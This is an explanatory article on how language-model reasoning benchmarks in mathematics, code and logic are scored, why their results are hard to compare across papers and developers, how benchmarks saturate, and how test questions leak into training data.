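# Reasoning benchmarks for language models, 2019 to 2025, and why their results are hard to compare

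## How a reasoning benchmark produces a score

A reasoning benchmark measures how well a language model solves problems that take several steps. It consists of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Most of the questions come from mathematics, programming and logic. The result is usually a single percentage, listed in a table beside other models' percentages. The number of these benchmarks grew from a handful in 2019 to hundreds by 2025.

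Researchers use those tables to choose between methods. In *Lecture 12* of a course on training language models, Lambert bases every training decision in the course on benchmark numbers. Buyers read the tables too. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from NIST, the US standards agency, lists procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. AI developers have safety frameworks that call for extra precautions once a model reaches a certain level of capability, and they judge whether it has partly from test results.

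A language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next token. A token is a small piece of text, such as a short word, part of a longer word, a digit or a punctuation mark. To produce an answer, the program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. A chain of thought is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

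A model's score depends heavily on whether it writes out its working. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to write full solutions to school arithmetic problems, and it solved 20.6% of them. A model of the same size trained to give only the final answer solved 5.2%.

### One arithmetic problem, from item to published number

The problems in that experiment came from GSM8K, a benchmark that the same paper introduced. People wrote about 8,500 word problems for it. Each problem, or item, takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, lists 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing.

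In one test item, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The question is how much money she makes per day. The item comes with a reference answer, 18, and reference working: 16 − 3 − 4 leaves 9 eggs, and 9 × 2 is 18. EvalScope's *GSM8K* page shows both.

The evaluator, whoever runs the test, first decides which items to use. The obvious choice for GSM8K is all 1,319, but evaluators sometimes run a sample to save money or lose a few items to technical problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, points out that OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 problems in a programming benchmark because of difficulties with its infrastructure. Items can also be faulty. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contain serious errors, which could still mean about two dozen in the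 test set.

The next step is the prompt, the text that the model receives. A harness, the software that sends items to a model, collects its answers and marks them, puts instructions around the duck problem. In Inspect Evals' *GSM8K*, the instructions are to solve the problem step by step and finish with a line that starts with "ANSWER:". By default, the harness also puts ten solved examples before the problem. Another harness, EvalScope, defaults to four examples and a final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box. The evaluator therefore chooses the wording, the number of examples and the form of the answer. Evaluators include examples partly out of habit from earlier models, which had no training in following instructions and needed a pattern to continue. Lambert says that eight examples were standard for GSM8K in that period and that everyone had switched to prompts with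 none by early 2025.

The model then continues the text, token by token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the model takes the most probable token every time, so in principle the same prompt always yields the same text. At higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often, and two runs on the duck problem may end in different answers. Cobbe and colleagues used temperature 0 for their single-attempt scores, but practice varies. Epoch AI found default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 in four pieces of software that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. The choice can affect scores, since according to Lambert, reasoning models need a temperature above 0 to do their best.

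The evaluator also limits the number of tokens a model can generate, and this limit can outweigh every other setting. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on the GSM8K test with the same prompts and marking, and changed only the limit. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256, and 93.18% with 1,024. Nobody would publish the 8-token score, but 256 tokens was the default in the harness that Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) used for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They raised the limit to 1,000 after noticing that it cut some models off in the middle of their working.

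Suppose the model's last sentence says that Janet makes $18 a day, or $126 a week. A person can see that the model reached the correct answer, $18, but a harness needs a rule to find it in the text, a step called answer extraction. A rule that takes the last number finds 126, and a rule that looks for the "ANSWER:" line finds nothing, so under either rule the item counts as wrong. A rule that searches for a dollar amount followed by "a day" would work here but fail on nearly every other item.

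Verma measured how much the choice of answer-extraction rule affects the score by applying three rules to one saved set of GSM8K outputs from Qwen3-8B. Taking the last number in each output gave 90.37%. Taking the number after a marker of four hash signs gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" and for equals signs, gave 54.59%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working. A harness can apply several rules to the same outputs and print a separate row for each, according to lm-evaluation-harness's *Filters* page, but a published table normally has room for only one of these scores.

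To mark a response, the evaluator compares the extracted answer with the reference answer. Even for a whole number, the evaluator has to decide whether "$18" and "18.0" match "18", and where in the output the answer may appear. Inspect, the software on which Inspect Evals runs, can accept the reference answer anywhere in the output, only at the end, or only if it is the entire output. Under the "anywhere" rule, a model that wrongly answered 180 would get the point, because 180 contains 18. Whichever rule applies, the evaluator doesn't mark the working, so a GSM8K score counts all correct final answers, including some that, as Cobbe and colleagues noted, are reached through flawed reasoning.

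After marking, each item has a 1 or a 0, and the harness averages these values. Verma's last-number rule marked 1,192 of 1,319 items correct, a score of 90.37%, so one item is worth about 0.08 of a percentage point. When each item gets a single attempt, the score is called pass@1. Evaluators often run the whole test several times and average the results, which still gives pass@1. If the model answers an item correctly in *c* of *n* attempts, the item contributes *c*/*n*. lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics* page describes three operations: score every response, reduce repeated runs to one value per item, and average over items. By default, the reduction keeps the first run and ignores the rest. Other scores use several attempts per item, such as pass@k, which counts an item as solved if any of *k* attempts is correct, and majority vote, which marks the most frequent answer.

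The results table shows the model's name, the benchmark, GSM8K, and the score, 90.4. The examples, prompt, temperature, token limit, extraction rule and treatment of repeated runs are recorded in a settings file. The *Task Configuration Reference* for lm-evaluation-harness lists the fields for entering them. Carefully written papers describe these settings in an appendix.

### How code and logic items differ

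Unlike the duck problem, a code item has no single reference answer, because many different programs can do the same job. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) therefore marked programs by running them. Its benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 items. In one of the simplest, the model receives the first line of a function named incr_list, a one-sentence description (return the list with every element increased by 1) and two examples of input and output, and has to write the rest of the function. The harness runs the result in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no damage, and checks it against hidden or visible test cases, 7.7 per item on average. The item counts as solved only if the function passes all of them. For code, the evaluator has to choose which tests to run and where to cut off the model's text, since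 a model that has finished one function can go on to write another.

HumanEval also shows why a single attempt is an unreliable measure of one item. Chen and colleagues printed three of their problems with the probability that one attempt by their 12-billion-parameter model, Codex, would pass: 0.9 for incr_list, 0.17 for a function that sums certain odd numbers, and 0.005 for one that decodes a scrambled string. On a benchmark of just these three items, the model's true pass@1 would be the average of those probabilities, 35.8%. No single run could produce that score, because about 76% of runs would give one correct answer out of three, 16% would give two, and 8% would give none. With 164 items, most of this random variation averages out, but not all of it.

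Most logic items are multiple-choice questions. In LogiQA, for example, which Cobbe and colleagues describe as a mix of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, the model gets a short passage, a question about what follows from it and four options. A typical passage might say that every member of a committee voted for one of two plans and that nobody from the north voted for the first. The options would be four conclusions, only one of which holds. The lm-evaluation-harness guide *Your First Task* shows the usual layout for four-option items, with the options lettered A to D and "Answer:" at the end.

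The evaluator can collect the answer to a multiple-choice item in two ways. It can let the model write a response, as with the duck problem, and extract a letter. It can also have the harness read the probability the model assigns to each option and take the highest, without having the model generate text. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option items right and almost no items right on GSM8K or HumanEval, so a score of 30% is close to chance on a four-option logic test but far above it on an arithmetic test like GSM8K.

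### Three kinds of comparison

Readers of results tables compare two models in three situations that look alike on the page and deserve different amounts of trust.

The safest comparison is between two models on one benchmark in one paper, because the same team chose how to test both. Zhang and colleagues, who tested many models on GSM8K and on a newly written set of similar problems, gave every model five solved examples and took the last number in its output as the answer. They warn that their GSM8K scores may be lower than those the developers reported, since they did not search for the best prompt for each model. This does little harm to comparisons within the paper. But the test conditions were not quite identical, because models with downloadable weights ran at temperature 0 and commercial models ran at their providers' default temperature.

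Scoring two models with the same answer-extraction rule can also be unfair, because the choice of rule can decide which model scores higher. *vSkipper* (2026) compares a base model with a modified version of it on 1,319 GSM8K items, using the two extraction rules that come with lm-evaluation-harness. The modified model scored 5.31 points higher under the strict rule, which requires a number directly after four hash signs, but 5.53 points lower under the more flexible rule. On a fifth of the items, the base model had left out the hash signs or written something like "$21" after them, so the strict rule failed to extract an answer. The modified model tended to add a remark about its confidence after the answer, which caused extraction errors under the flexible rule.

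*Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always marking every model the same way. It allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to find out the most that each model can do, because a prompt that works badly for one model reveals little about that model's ability. As the *vSkipper* case shows, marking is the same only if the rule reads both models' answers correctly, and someone has to check that it does.

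Comparing two models on the same benchmark is much riskier when the scores come from different papers, because the procedures may differ. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) gives GSM8K results under a loose rule, which accepts the reference answer as part of a longer string, because Google's Gemma 3 models did badly under the strict one. *A Systematic Evaluation of On-Device LLMs* (2025) applies both a strict and a flexible extraction rule and reports the higher result. Both decisions are defensible and both papers disclose them, but a reader who compares either paper's scores with those from a paper that used strict marking is partly comparing rules. Verma's figures show that an apparent lead of 2.5 points, 90.37% in one paper against 87.87% in another, could come from the same 1,319 outputs of the same model.

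Differences in procedure do not always matter this much. Epoch AI found that the scores developers report on GPQA-Diamond agree with independent runs, even though nearly everyone words the prompt differently. Lambert is more sceptical about comparisons between companies, because each one tunes its test software to its own needs and rarely says how. He regards a gap of about one point between scores in two press releases as noise. The two views are compatible, since agreement on one fairly simple multiple-choice test doesn't show that scores would also agree on benchmarks that leave testers more choices.

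If two models were tested on different benchmarks, a reader can learn almost nothing by comparing their scores alone, because a percentage depends on how hard the items are as much as on how able the model is. Verma ran a single model, Qwen3-14B, on three tests. It scored 94.31% on GSM8K, 87.80% on HumanEval and 76.90% on a sample of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. If the first two scores had appeared in separate papers under different model names, a reader might have concluded that one model was stronger by six and a half points. Separating item difficulty from model ability requires results from at least some models run on both tests.

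## How mathematics, code and logic benchmarks multiplied from 2019 to 2025

Between 2019 and 2025, developers and researchers kept changing the tests they used to compare models. The table lists the main ones. Item counts are for the first published version unless otherwise noted.

| Field | Benchmark | Year | Items | Item type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics Dataset | 2019 | 2 million training and 10,000 test items per question type | generated school question, short typed answer |
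| | MathQA | 2019 | about 37,000 | word problem with five options |
| | GSM8K | 2021 | 7,473 training, 1,319 test | word problem, whole number |
| | MATH | 2021 | 7,500 training, 5,000 test | competition problem, number or expression |
| | OlympiadBench | 2024 | 8,476 | mathematics or physics problem, many with images |
| | AIME 2024, AIME 2025 | 2024, 2025 | 30 each | contest problem, whole number from 0 to 999 |
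| | FrontierMath | 2024 | several hundred, mostly unpublished | research-level problem, answer checkable by program |
| Code | HumanEval | 2021 | 164 | one Python function |
| | MBPP | 2021 | 974 | one short Python program |
| | APPS | 2021 | 10,000, half for testing | programming-contest or interview problem |
| | SWE-bench | 2023 | 2,294 | repair to an existing software project |
| | LiveCodeBench | 2024 | 400, growing since | recent programming-contest problem |
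| | SWE-bench Pro | 2025 | 1,865 | longer change to an existing project |
| Logic | ReClor | 2020 | 6,138 | short passage with four options |
| | LogiQA | 2020 | 8,678 | short passage with four options |
| | FOLIO | 2022 | about 1,430 | premises and a conclusion: true, false or unknown |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 2022 | 6,511 in 23 tasks | mixed puzzles |
| | ZebraLogic | 2025 | 1,000 | grid puzzle |
| | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 2025 | 4,520 in 23 tasks | mixed puzzles |
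| Mixed | GPQA | 2023 | 448, of which 198 form the Diamond set | science question with four options |
| | Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | 2,500 in the final version | expert question from any subject |

### From school arithmetic to research problems

*Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepMind's Mathematics Dataset, a set of questions written by a program. The program usually picks an answer first and works backwards to a question. One question gives a string of twelve letters and asks for the probability of drawing q, q and l in that order, which is 1/110. A response is marked correct only if it matches the reference answer character for character. Some test questions use larger numbers or longer chains of steps than any in the training set, to show whether a model has learned a rule or only a range of cases.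 Because the same program made the training questions, the researchers could also guarantee that at most 2% of the ordinary test questions had appeared in training. Testers of general-purpose language models cannot guarantee this, because those models learn from huge collections of web text.

Generated questions vary little in wording, and most later mathematics benchmarks use problems written by people. MathQA took exam-style word problems from an older collection and added step-by-step programs for solving them. Cobbe and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of MathQA's data contains inconsistencies. MATH appeared in the same year as GSM8K and is much harder, with 12,500 problems from competitions for school students. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) described such problem solving as beyond the capabilities of computers.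 Cobbe and colleagues thought MATH was too hard to accurately measure the progress of the models of the time.

The early code benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, all require a self-contained program. SWE-bench uses real maintenance work instead. The model receives a bug report and the full code of an existing Python project, and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. SWE-bench Pro keeps that format but requires longer changes, some of them in companies' private code. LiveCodeBench returned to contest problems and adds new ones as contests take place.

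In logic, ReClor and LogiQA reuse questions from exams for people, such as law-school admission tests and the Chinese civil service exam. FOLIO pairs each short argument with a translation into formal logic, which lets a program verify the label. BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks, taken from a larger collection, on which earlier models had failed to beat the average human rater. ZebraLogic generates puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house, and adding houses makes the puzzles harder.

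Logic tests have had much less influence on published results than mathematics and code tests. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) lists 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used to present their models, and classifies only one, HellaSwag, under commonsense and logical reasoning. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a sentence, which has little to do with deduction. None of the three companies used ReClor or LogiQA in the documents that Deveci and Ataman collected. Evidence of how well commercial models reason from premises therefore comes mostly from academic papers, or from mixed tests such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, where a wrong answer can come from missing knowledge as easily as from bad reasoning.

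### Saturation and replacement

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models. GSM8K became saturated much faster than its makers had reason to expect. The largest model in their 2021 experiments had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Cobbe and colleagues extended the trend from smaller models and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many, to solve 80% of the problems. In 2023, *TinyGSM* reported 81.5% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

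The forecast assumed that models would keep learning from GSM8K's own training problems in the same way. The small model learned instead from a large set of synthetic problems, which a larger model had written in imitation of existing ones, and a second small model chose among its candidate answers. The forecast may have been right about the original method, but researchers changed the method, so it was not a reliable guide to how long the test would stay difficult.

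By early 2024, *OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) could cite scores of 97.0% on GSM8K and 84.3% on MATH for GPT-4 with special prompting techniques. That GSM8K score leaves about 40 items wrong. The two dozen or so items that may be faulty could account for more than half of those, so a model that gained another point might only be matching errors in the answer key.

Chaoqun He and colleagues responded with a harder test, on which the best model at the time, GPT-4V, scored 17.97% overall, 21.70% in mathematics and 10.74% in physics. Other teams also turned to harder problems. AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, supplies 30 new problems every year, and FrontierMath's problems come from professional mathematicians. But new contests don't stay hard for long either. The 2025 AIME took place in February, and in April OpenAI announced that its model o4-mini had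 scored 99.5% on it using a Python interpreter.

Deveci and Ataman observe that once a company's models do well on a test, the company reports that test less often in later announcements or drops it. Scores then fall when a harder test is introduced. Deveci and Ataman take this as a sign that apparent reasoning ability may depend on a test's design and on prior exposure to it, including contamination (the presence of test items in training data). But some of the fall comes from how questions are selected. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam tried candidate questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. Scores on such a test start low whatever the models' general ability, and a rise in the following year partly reflects newer models that were not used to filter the questions.

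### How many benchmarks have saturated

Deveci and Ataman counted a benchmark as passed if any model from the three companies had scored 80% or more. By that standard, models had passed 27 of the 52 benchmarks. Of the other 25, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024, and the two older ones both involve video. They concluded that models had surpassed nearly all benchmarks released before 2025.

Their own list supports a weaker claim, since it contains 18 benchmarks dated 2025, 16 dated 2024 and 18 from earlier years.

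| Release year | Benchmarks in the list | Passed 80% | Not passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 or earlier | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| 2024 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 2025 | 18 | 3 | 15 |

Scores on half of the 2024 benchmarks were still below 80% when Deveci and Ataman wrote. A typical benchmark in this list took more than a year to pass that mark, which is still a short time for a benchmark to remain useful.

The 80% line is also a crude measure of saturation. A large test still ranks the five best models if they score 81%, 85%, 89%, 93% and 97%. A test can also stop being useful before any model passes 80%, for example if faulty items keep every model at 78%.

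Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure the loss of separation directly. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only tests that had clear marking rules, recent leaderboards and appearances in at least five reports, then added others to cover missing types, which brought the final set to 60.

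Their saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth models on a leaderboard with the gap that chance could produce. For scores *s₁* and *s₅*, written as fractions, and a test of *n* items, the chance element is

SE = √[ *s₁*(1 − *s₁*)/√*n* + *s₅*(1 − *s₅*)/√*n* ]

and the index is exp(−(gap/SE)²). It approaches 1 when the gap is tiny compared with chance and 0 when the models are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

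On MATH-500, a 500-item subset of MATH, for example, OpenAI's o3 led with 99.2% and Claude Opus 4 came fifth with 98.2%. The square root of 500 is about 22.4, which gives a chance element of 3.4 points. The one-point gap is 0.30 times that, which gives a very high index of 0.92.

The result depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The textbook standard error of a score, the typical size of its chance error, has *n* in the denominator. Akhtar and colleagues used √*n* instead to keep a few tests with hundreds of thousands of items from dominating the analysis, but this makes chance error look much larger than it is. With the ordinary formula, the chance error for MATH-500 shrinks to 0.7 of a point and the index to 0.14, which counts as low saturation. With √*n*, the gap between the top five models on Humanity's Last Exam fails the paper's own 95% test for a real difference, even though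 it was 11.4 points on 2,500 items, about nine ordinary standard errors.

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much this matters across the whole set. When they switched to the ordinary formula, only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same rating on their five-level saturation scale. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% did. The ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated hardly changed, with rank correlations around 0.9. The ranking is therefore much less sensitive to these choices than their headline figure, that 29 of 60 benchmarks show high or very high saturation.

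The 29 also include tests that no model has solved. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models score close together but well below the ceiling, but the formula does not take the ceiling into account. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, gets an index of 0.99 because its top models all score about 79%, within 1.09 points of each other. Deveci and Ataman's rule would not count those scores as passing.

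### What makes a benchmark last

Older benchmarks are somewhat more saturated. Of those released in the past 24 months, 42.9% had reached the high saturation level, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. Akhtar and colleagues describe this trend as modest and not statistically significant on its own, but age had one of the two most consistent effects when they analysed all the properties together.

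The other was the number of test items, and larger tests were less saturated. Some of this follows from the formula, because a larger *n* lowers the index even if no score changes. If MATH-500 had 5,000 items and the models' scores stayed the same, its index would drop from 0.92 to 0.76. The practical advice still holds because a larger test can detect smaller differences, but the study can't show that size slows the models' progress towards the ceiling.

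Private test data made no visible difference. Akhtar and colleagues treat this as refuting the idea that hidden questions protect a benchmark, but their data don't support so strong a conclusion. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, and a comparison of 4 with 56 would detect only a very large effect. Hidden questions can also keep scores trustworthy even if all the leading models end up close together, a benefit the index doesn't measure.

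The evidence on answer format is better balanced. The set has 28 benchmarks with fixed answer options and 31 with open answers, and the two groups are of similar age and saturated at similar rates. Expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, but the crowdsourced ones are older on average, so the effects of authorship and age are hard to separate. Surprisingly, one of the examples of a durable expert-written test is BIG-Bench Hard. BIG-Bench Extra Hard was created to replace it because top models had nearly perfect scores on many of its tasks.

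### One name, several tests

Long-lived benchmarks tend to gain subsets and new versions, and results tables often give only the name these share. "MATH" can mean all 5,000 test problems, the 500 in MATH-500, or a harder subset. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* describes this harder subset as the 1,324 test problems with the highest of five difficulty ratings.

MATH-500 exists because researchers at OpenAI wanted more training data. In 2023 they moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into their training set and kept 500, drawn at random, for testing. The subset is therefore about as hard as the full test, and it takes much less compute to run, which helps explain why others adopted it. The choice between MATH and MATH-500 can still matter, because a score on the full test would be nearly meaningless for a model trained on the other 4,500 problems.

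GPQA's Diamond set differs because its makers selected the questions for quality. A question got in if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the skilled non-experts who tried it failed. So a score on these 198 questions doesn't estimate the score on all 448. Each question is also worth about half a percentage point, compared with less than a quarter in the full set.

LiveCodeBench adds new contest problems over time, and grew from 400 at first to 1,055 by April 2025. Each problem is labelled with the date of its contest, and evaluators choose a window of dates, ideally one that starts after the model's training data ends. Two LiveCodeBench scores may therefore come from windows that share few or no problems, and the contests in one window can be harder than those in another. Readers need each window's start and end dates, or at least the version number, to compare the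 scores.

Models can be scored on different questions even within one version of a benchmark. About two thirds of the problems in OlympiadBench (He et al.) are at the level of the Chinese college entrance exam, and only a third are at competition level. OlympiadBench left its 1,748 proof problems out of the main experiment because no accurate automatic marking existed for them, and it gave models that can't process images only the text questions. A text-only model's score therefore covers a different set of questions from GPT-4V's 17.97%.

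Specialists mix up these versions too. Deveci and Ataman describe MATH-500 as a challenging subset of MATH, give GPQA Diamond 448 questions instead of 198, and list SWE-bench Verified with the 2,294 tasks of the full SWE-bench, although it has only 500, which human reviewers had checked. Akhtar and colleagues give GPQA Diamond 564 questions. They also date MATH-500 to March 2021, when MATH appeared, which overstates its age by about two years in a study that treats age as a main factor. Their error about GPQA Diamond's size makes little difference, because the five leading scores they print, from 87.7% down to 82.9%, give a high index with either size, 0.80 for 564 questions and 0.88 for 198.

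### What developers choose to report

Even when the benchmark versions are clear, two developers may report few of the same benchmarks. Deveci and Ataman found limited overlap between the benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported, and found that the selection also changed between models from the same company.

OpenAI introduced o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 with results on more than a dozen benchmarks. Five weeks later, Anthropic introduced Claude 4 with a main table of seven. Five benchmarks appear in both announcements: GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, SWE-bench Verified, TAU-bench (simulated customer service) and MMMU (college-level questions with images).

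Differences in test conditions reduce the number of benchmarks that can be compared. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic ran all of them. Each company also used its own scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent. On TAU-bench, Anthropic added its own instructions to the prompt. For GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and MMMU, both companies used the same questions, but each set its own limit on how much the model could write before answering. Results on these three benchmarks are therefore roughly comparable, but no benchmark had identical conditions in both announcements. Anthropic's table still lists o3's scores in a column next to Claude's, as such tables usually do.

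A company that chooses which benchmarks to report can pick those on which its model does well. Suppose the scores of two equally good models on ten benchmarks differ only by chance, typically by two points in either direction. If the developer of one model publishes only its five most favourable results, that model will appear to lead by about 1.5 points on average, even though every published number is correct. An outsider usually can't tell whether a benchmark is missing because it had saturated, because it cost too much to run or because the result was poor.

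Deveci and Ataman argue that this fragmentation defeats the purpose of benchmarks, which is to compare models. They want developers to report the same benchmarks and the field to standardise evaluation further. But a fixed list would soon become useless. If the three companies had agreed in 2021 to keep reporting GSM8K and HumanEval, their scores on those tests would now be comparable but almost identical. Akhtar and colleagues therefore recommend updating the questions regularly and setting rules for when to retire a test. Variety also helps because developers find it harder to tune a model to fifty tests than to two.

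The reply justifies new tests, but not different tests for each company. Developers could keep reporting an old benchmark for a year after adopting a new one, which would give readers a set of models with scores on both. Such overlaps also make it possible to put different benchmarks on one scale. Deveci and Ataman's own results suggest that the set of shared tests could be small, because a model that improves on one benchmark generally improves on others of the same type. But the size of the improvement varies, so a few shared tests would be better at showing which model is ahead than by how much.

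### Where the tests stood in 2026

GSM8K and MATH no longer separate the leading models. On MATH-500, the top five models in Akhtar and colleagues' data score within one point of one another, just below 100%. The spread on GPQA Diamond was larger, at 4.8 points, but that is fewer than ten of its 198 questions.

Among the code tests, LiveCodeBench reached the high level despite regularly adding new questions, with an index of 0.77 and 3.9 points between first and fifth place. By May 2026 OpenAI had stopped using SWE-bench Verified, citing faulty tasks and models' exposure to the projects in training. SWE-bench Verified had been one of the five benchmarks that appeared in both the OpenAI and Anthropic announcements a year earlier.

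Of the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined in detail, Humanity's Last Exam separated models most clearly, with an index of 0.22. However, their sample leaderboards for MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond consist of models from 2025, and a spread among those models is weak evidence about the models that companies were selling by the end of 2026.

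## Test questions that models have seen in training

A benchmark score should show how well a model solves problems that are new to it. If some of the test questions were in the training data, part of the score may come from memory. This matters most when people compare models, because two models rarely have the same exposure to a test.

### How test questions reach the training data

The simplest way for test questions to enter training data is through the web. Developers train models on text from a vast number of websites, many of which contain public benchmarks. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point to GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, where people store benchmark problems with the official solutions. Contest problems spread further because participants post and discuss their solutions on forums. A model trained on such pages learns the steps of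 the solution as well as the answer.

Developers try to remove these copies before training. The usual filter looks for strings of several consecutive words, called n-grams, that a training document shares with a test item. It catches word-for-word copies but misses reworded ones. Suppose a web page contains a version of GSM8K's duck problem in which a farmer's hens lay 16 eggs a day, and the farmer keeps seven and sells the rest for $2 each. The two texts share no long string of words, but the answer to both is 18.

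In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such copies in the published training data of Olmo 3. They converted test items and training texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when two texts have similar meanings, and examined the closest matches. They searched 1% of the data from the main training phase and all the data from fine-tuning, the later training on smaller, selected datasets. They found equivalent versions of 78% of the problems in a set from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. They also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic's 1,000 grid puzzles, but no copies of the murder mysteries in the MuSR benchmark.

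The ZebraLogic copies were in the data for reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for good answers, even though Olmo 3's developers also used ZebraLogic to evaluate the model. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely cause. But the score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, where they found no copies. Even if the copies explain all of the later rise, they account for only 4.5 of the 32.9 points.

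Test questions can also enter training through synthetic data. Many developers have a language model rewrite existing problems to produce more training data. This is legitimate if the originals come from a benchmark's training questions, but if a test question is included by mistake, an n-gram filter will probably miss the rewritten version.

A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on any of the test's items. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers choose which version of a model to release by its benchmark scores. Suppose a developer has ten versions, each of which would solve 80% of problems like those in GSM8K, and releases the one that scores highest on the 1,319 test items. Each score has a chance error of about 1.1 points, so if the errors are independent, the released version will typically score about 81.7%.

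### The GPQA leak in Soofi S

In July 2026 a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open model for German and English. Its training data included QA-base, a collection of practice questions that the consortium had made by rewording the training questions of 25 standard benchmarks. Soon after the release, outsiders who examined the published data found reworded test questions from GPQA, including its Diamond set, in English and in machine-translated German. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirmed the finding in a revision of their technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*.

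The mistake happened because GPQA's entire test set is on Hugging Face under the site's default label, "train", even though GPQA has no training questions. The consortium's software selected data by label, so it included the test in the training data. The same error let in questions from three other tests, none of which the consortium used to evaluate the model.

Nobody noticed the leak during training, even though the team tracked the model's scores through the phase that included QA-base. The GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the leaked questions came in. This gain of 11.1 points looked normal because HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and the science and mathematics part of MMLU by 9.0 over the same phase. Some of the gain may well have come from ordinary learning, but it's impossible to tell how much from the published figures, because nobody trained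 the same model without the leaked questions.

At launch, the German consortium that built Soofi S reported that the model beat Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, or 19 of the 198 questions (The Decoder, *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model*, 2026). The consortium attributed the lead to its mix of training data. It has since withdrawn its GPQA scores, along with a group of held-out tests that contained GPQA, and recalculated the averages for every model in the comparison. Soofi S's average on English tests rose from 70.1 to 77.3, although the model had not changed. Averages from the old and new reports are not comparable because they cover different sets of tests.

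The consortium now checks each dataset against a list based on the benchmark's original publication, and screens its final training data for n-gram overlap with its tests. The dataset check would have prevented this leak, but the overlap screen might have missed it because the questions were reworded and half of the leaked material was in translation. Nicolas Flores-Herr, a project participant, told The Decoder that the incident shows the value of openness, since outsiders could find the problem only because the data was public. For the same reason, a similar mistake in a model with secret training data could easily go unnoticed.

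### How much exposure raises a score

Researchers can measure the effect by deliberately adding test items to training data. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text containing different numbers of copies of the MATH test set. Models trained on more copies scored higher on MATH. The largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than the models in most results tables.

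Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of half the items from MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP, with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then tested it on both halves. On some of these benchmarks, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the items it had trained on and the others. Reworded copies raised accuracy as much as exact ones, but texts that were merely similar had no effect. When the researchers mixed copies into clean data at roughly the rate they had found in Olmo 3's own training data, scores still rose by around 15 points.

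The gains usually did not carry over to related benchmarks, for example from MBPP to HumanEval, even though both consist of short Python tasks. The model had apparently learned something useful for one benchmark but not much about programming in general. If training on some of a benchmark's items also raises scores on the others, contamination is harder to detect, because a comparison between seen and unseen items will miss part of the effect.

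### Which benchmarks are most exposed

The table ranks five kinds of benchmark by how likely a model is to have seen the exact questions, from most to least likely.

| Kind of benchmark | Example | What protects it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old public set | GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval | developers filter copies out of training data | reworded copies, published solutions, years of tuning against the test |
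| Yearly contest | AIME | the problems are new on the day | later models can train on them |
| Date-windowed set | LiveCodeBench | evaluators use only problems newer than the training data | uncertain training dates, close relatives of older problems |
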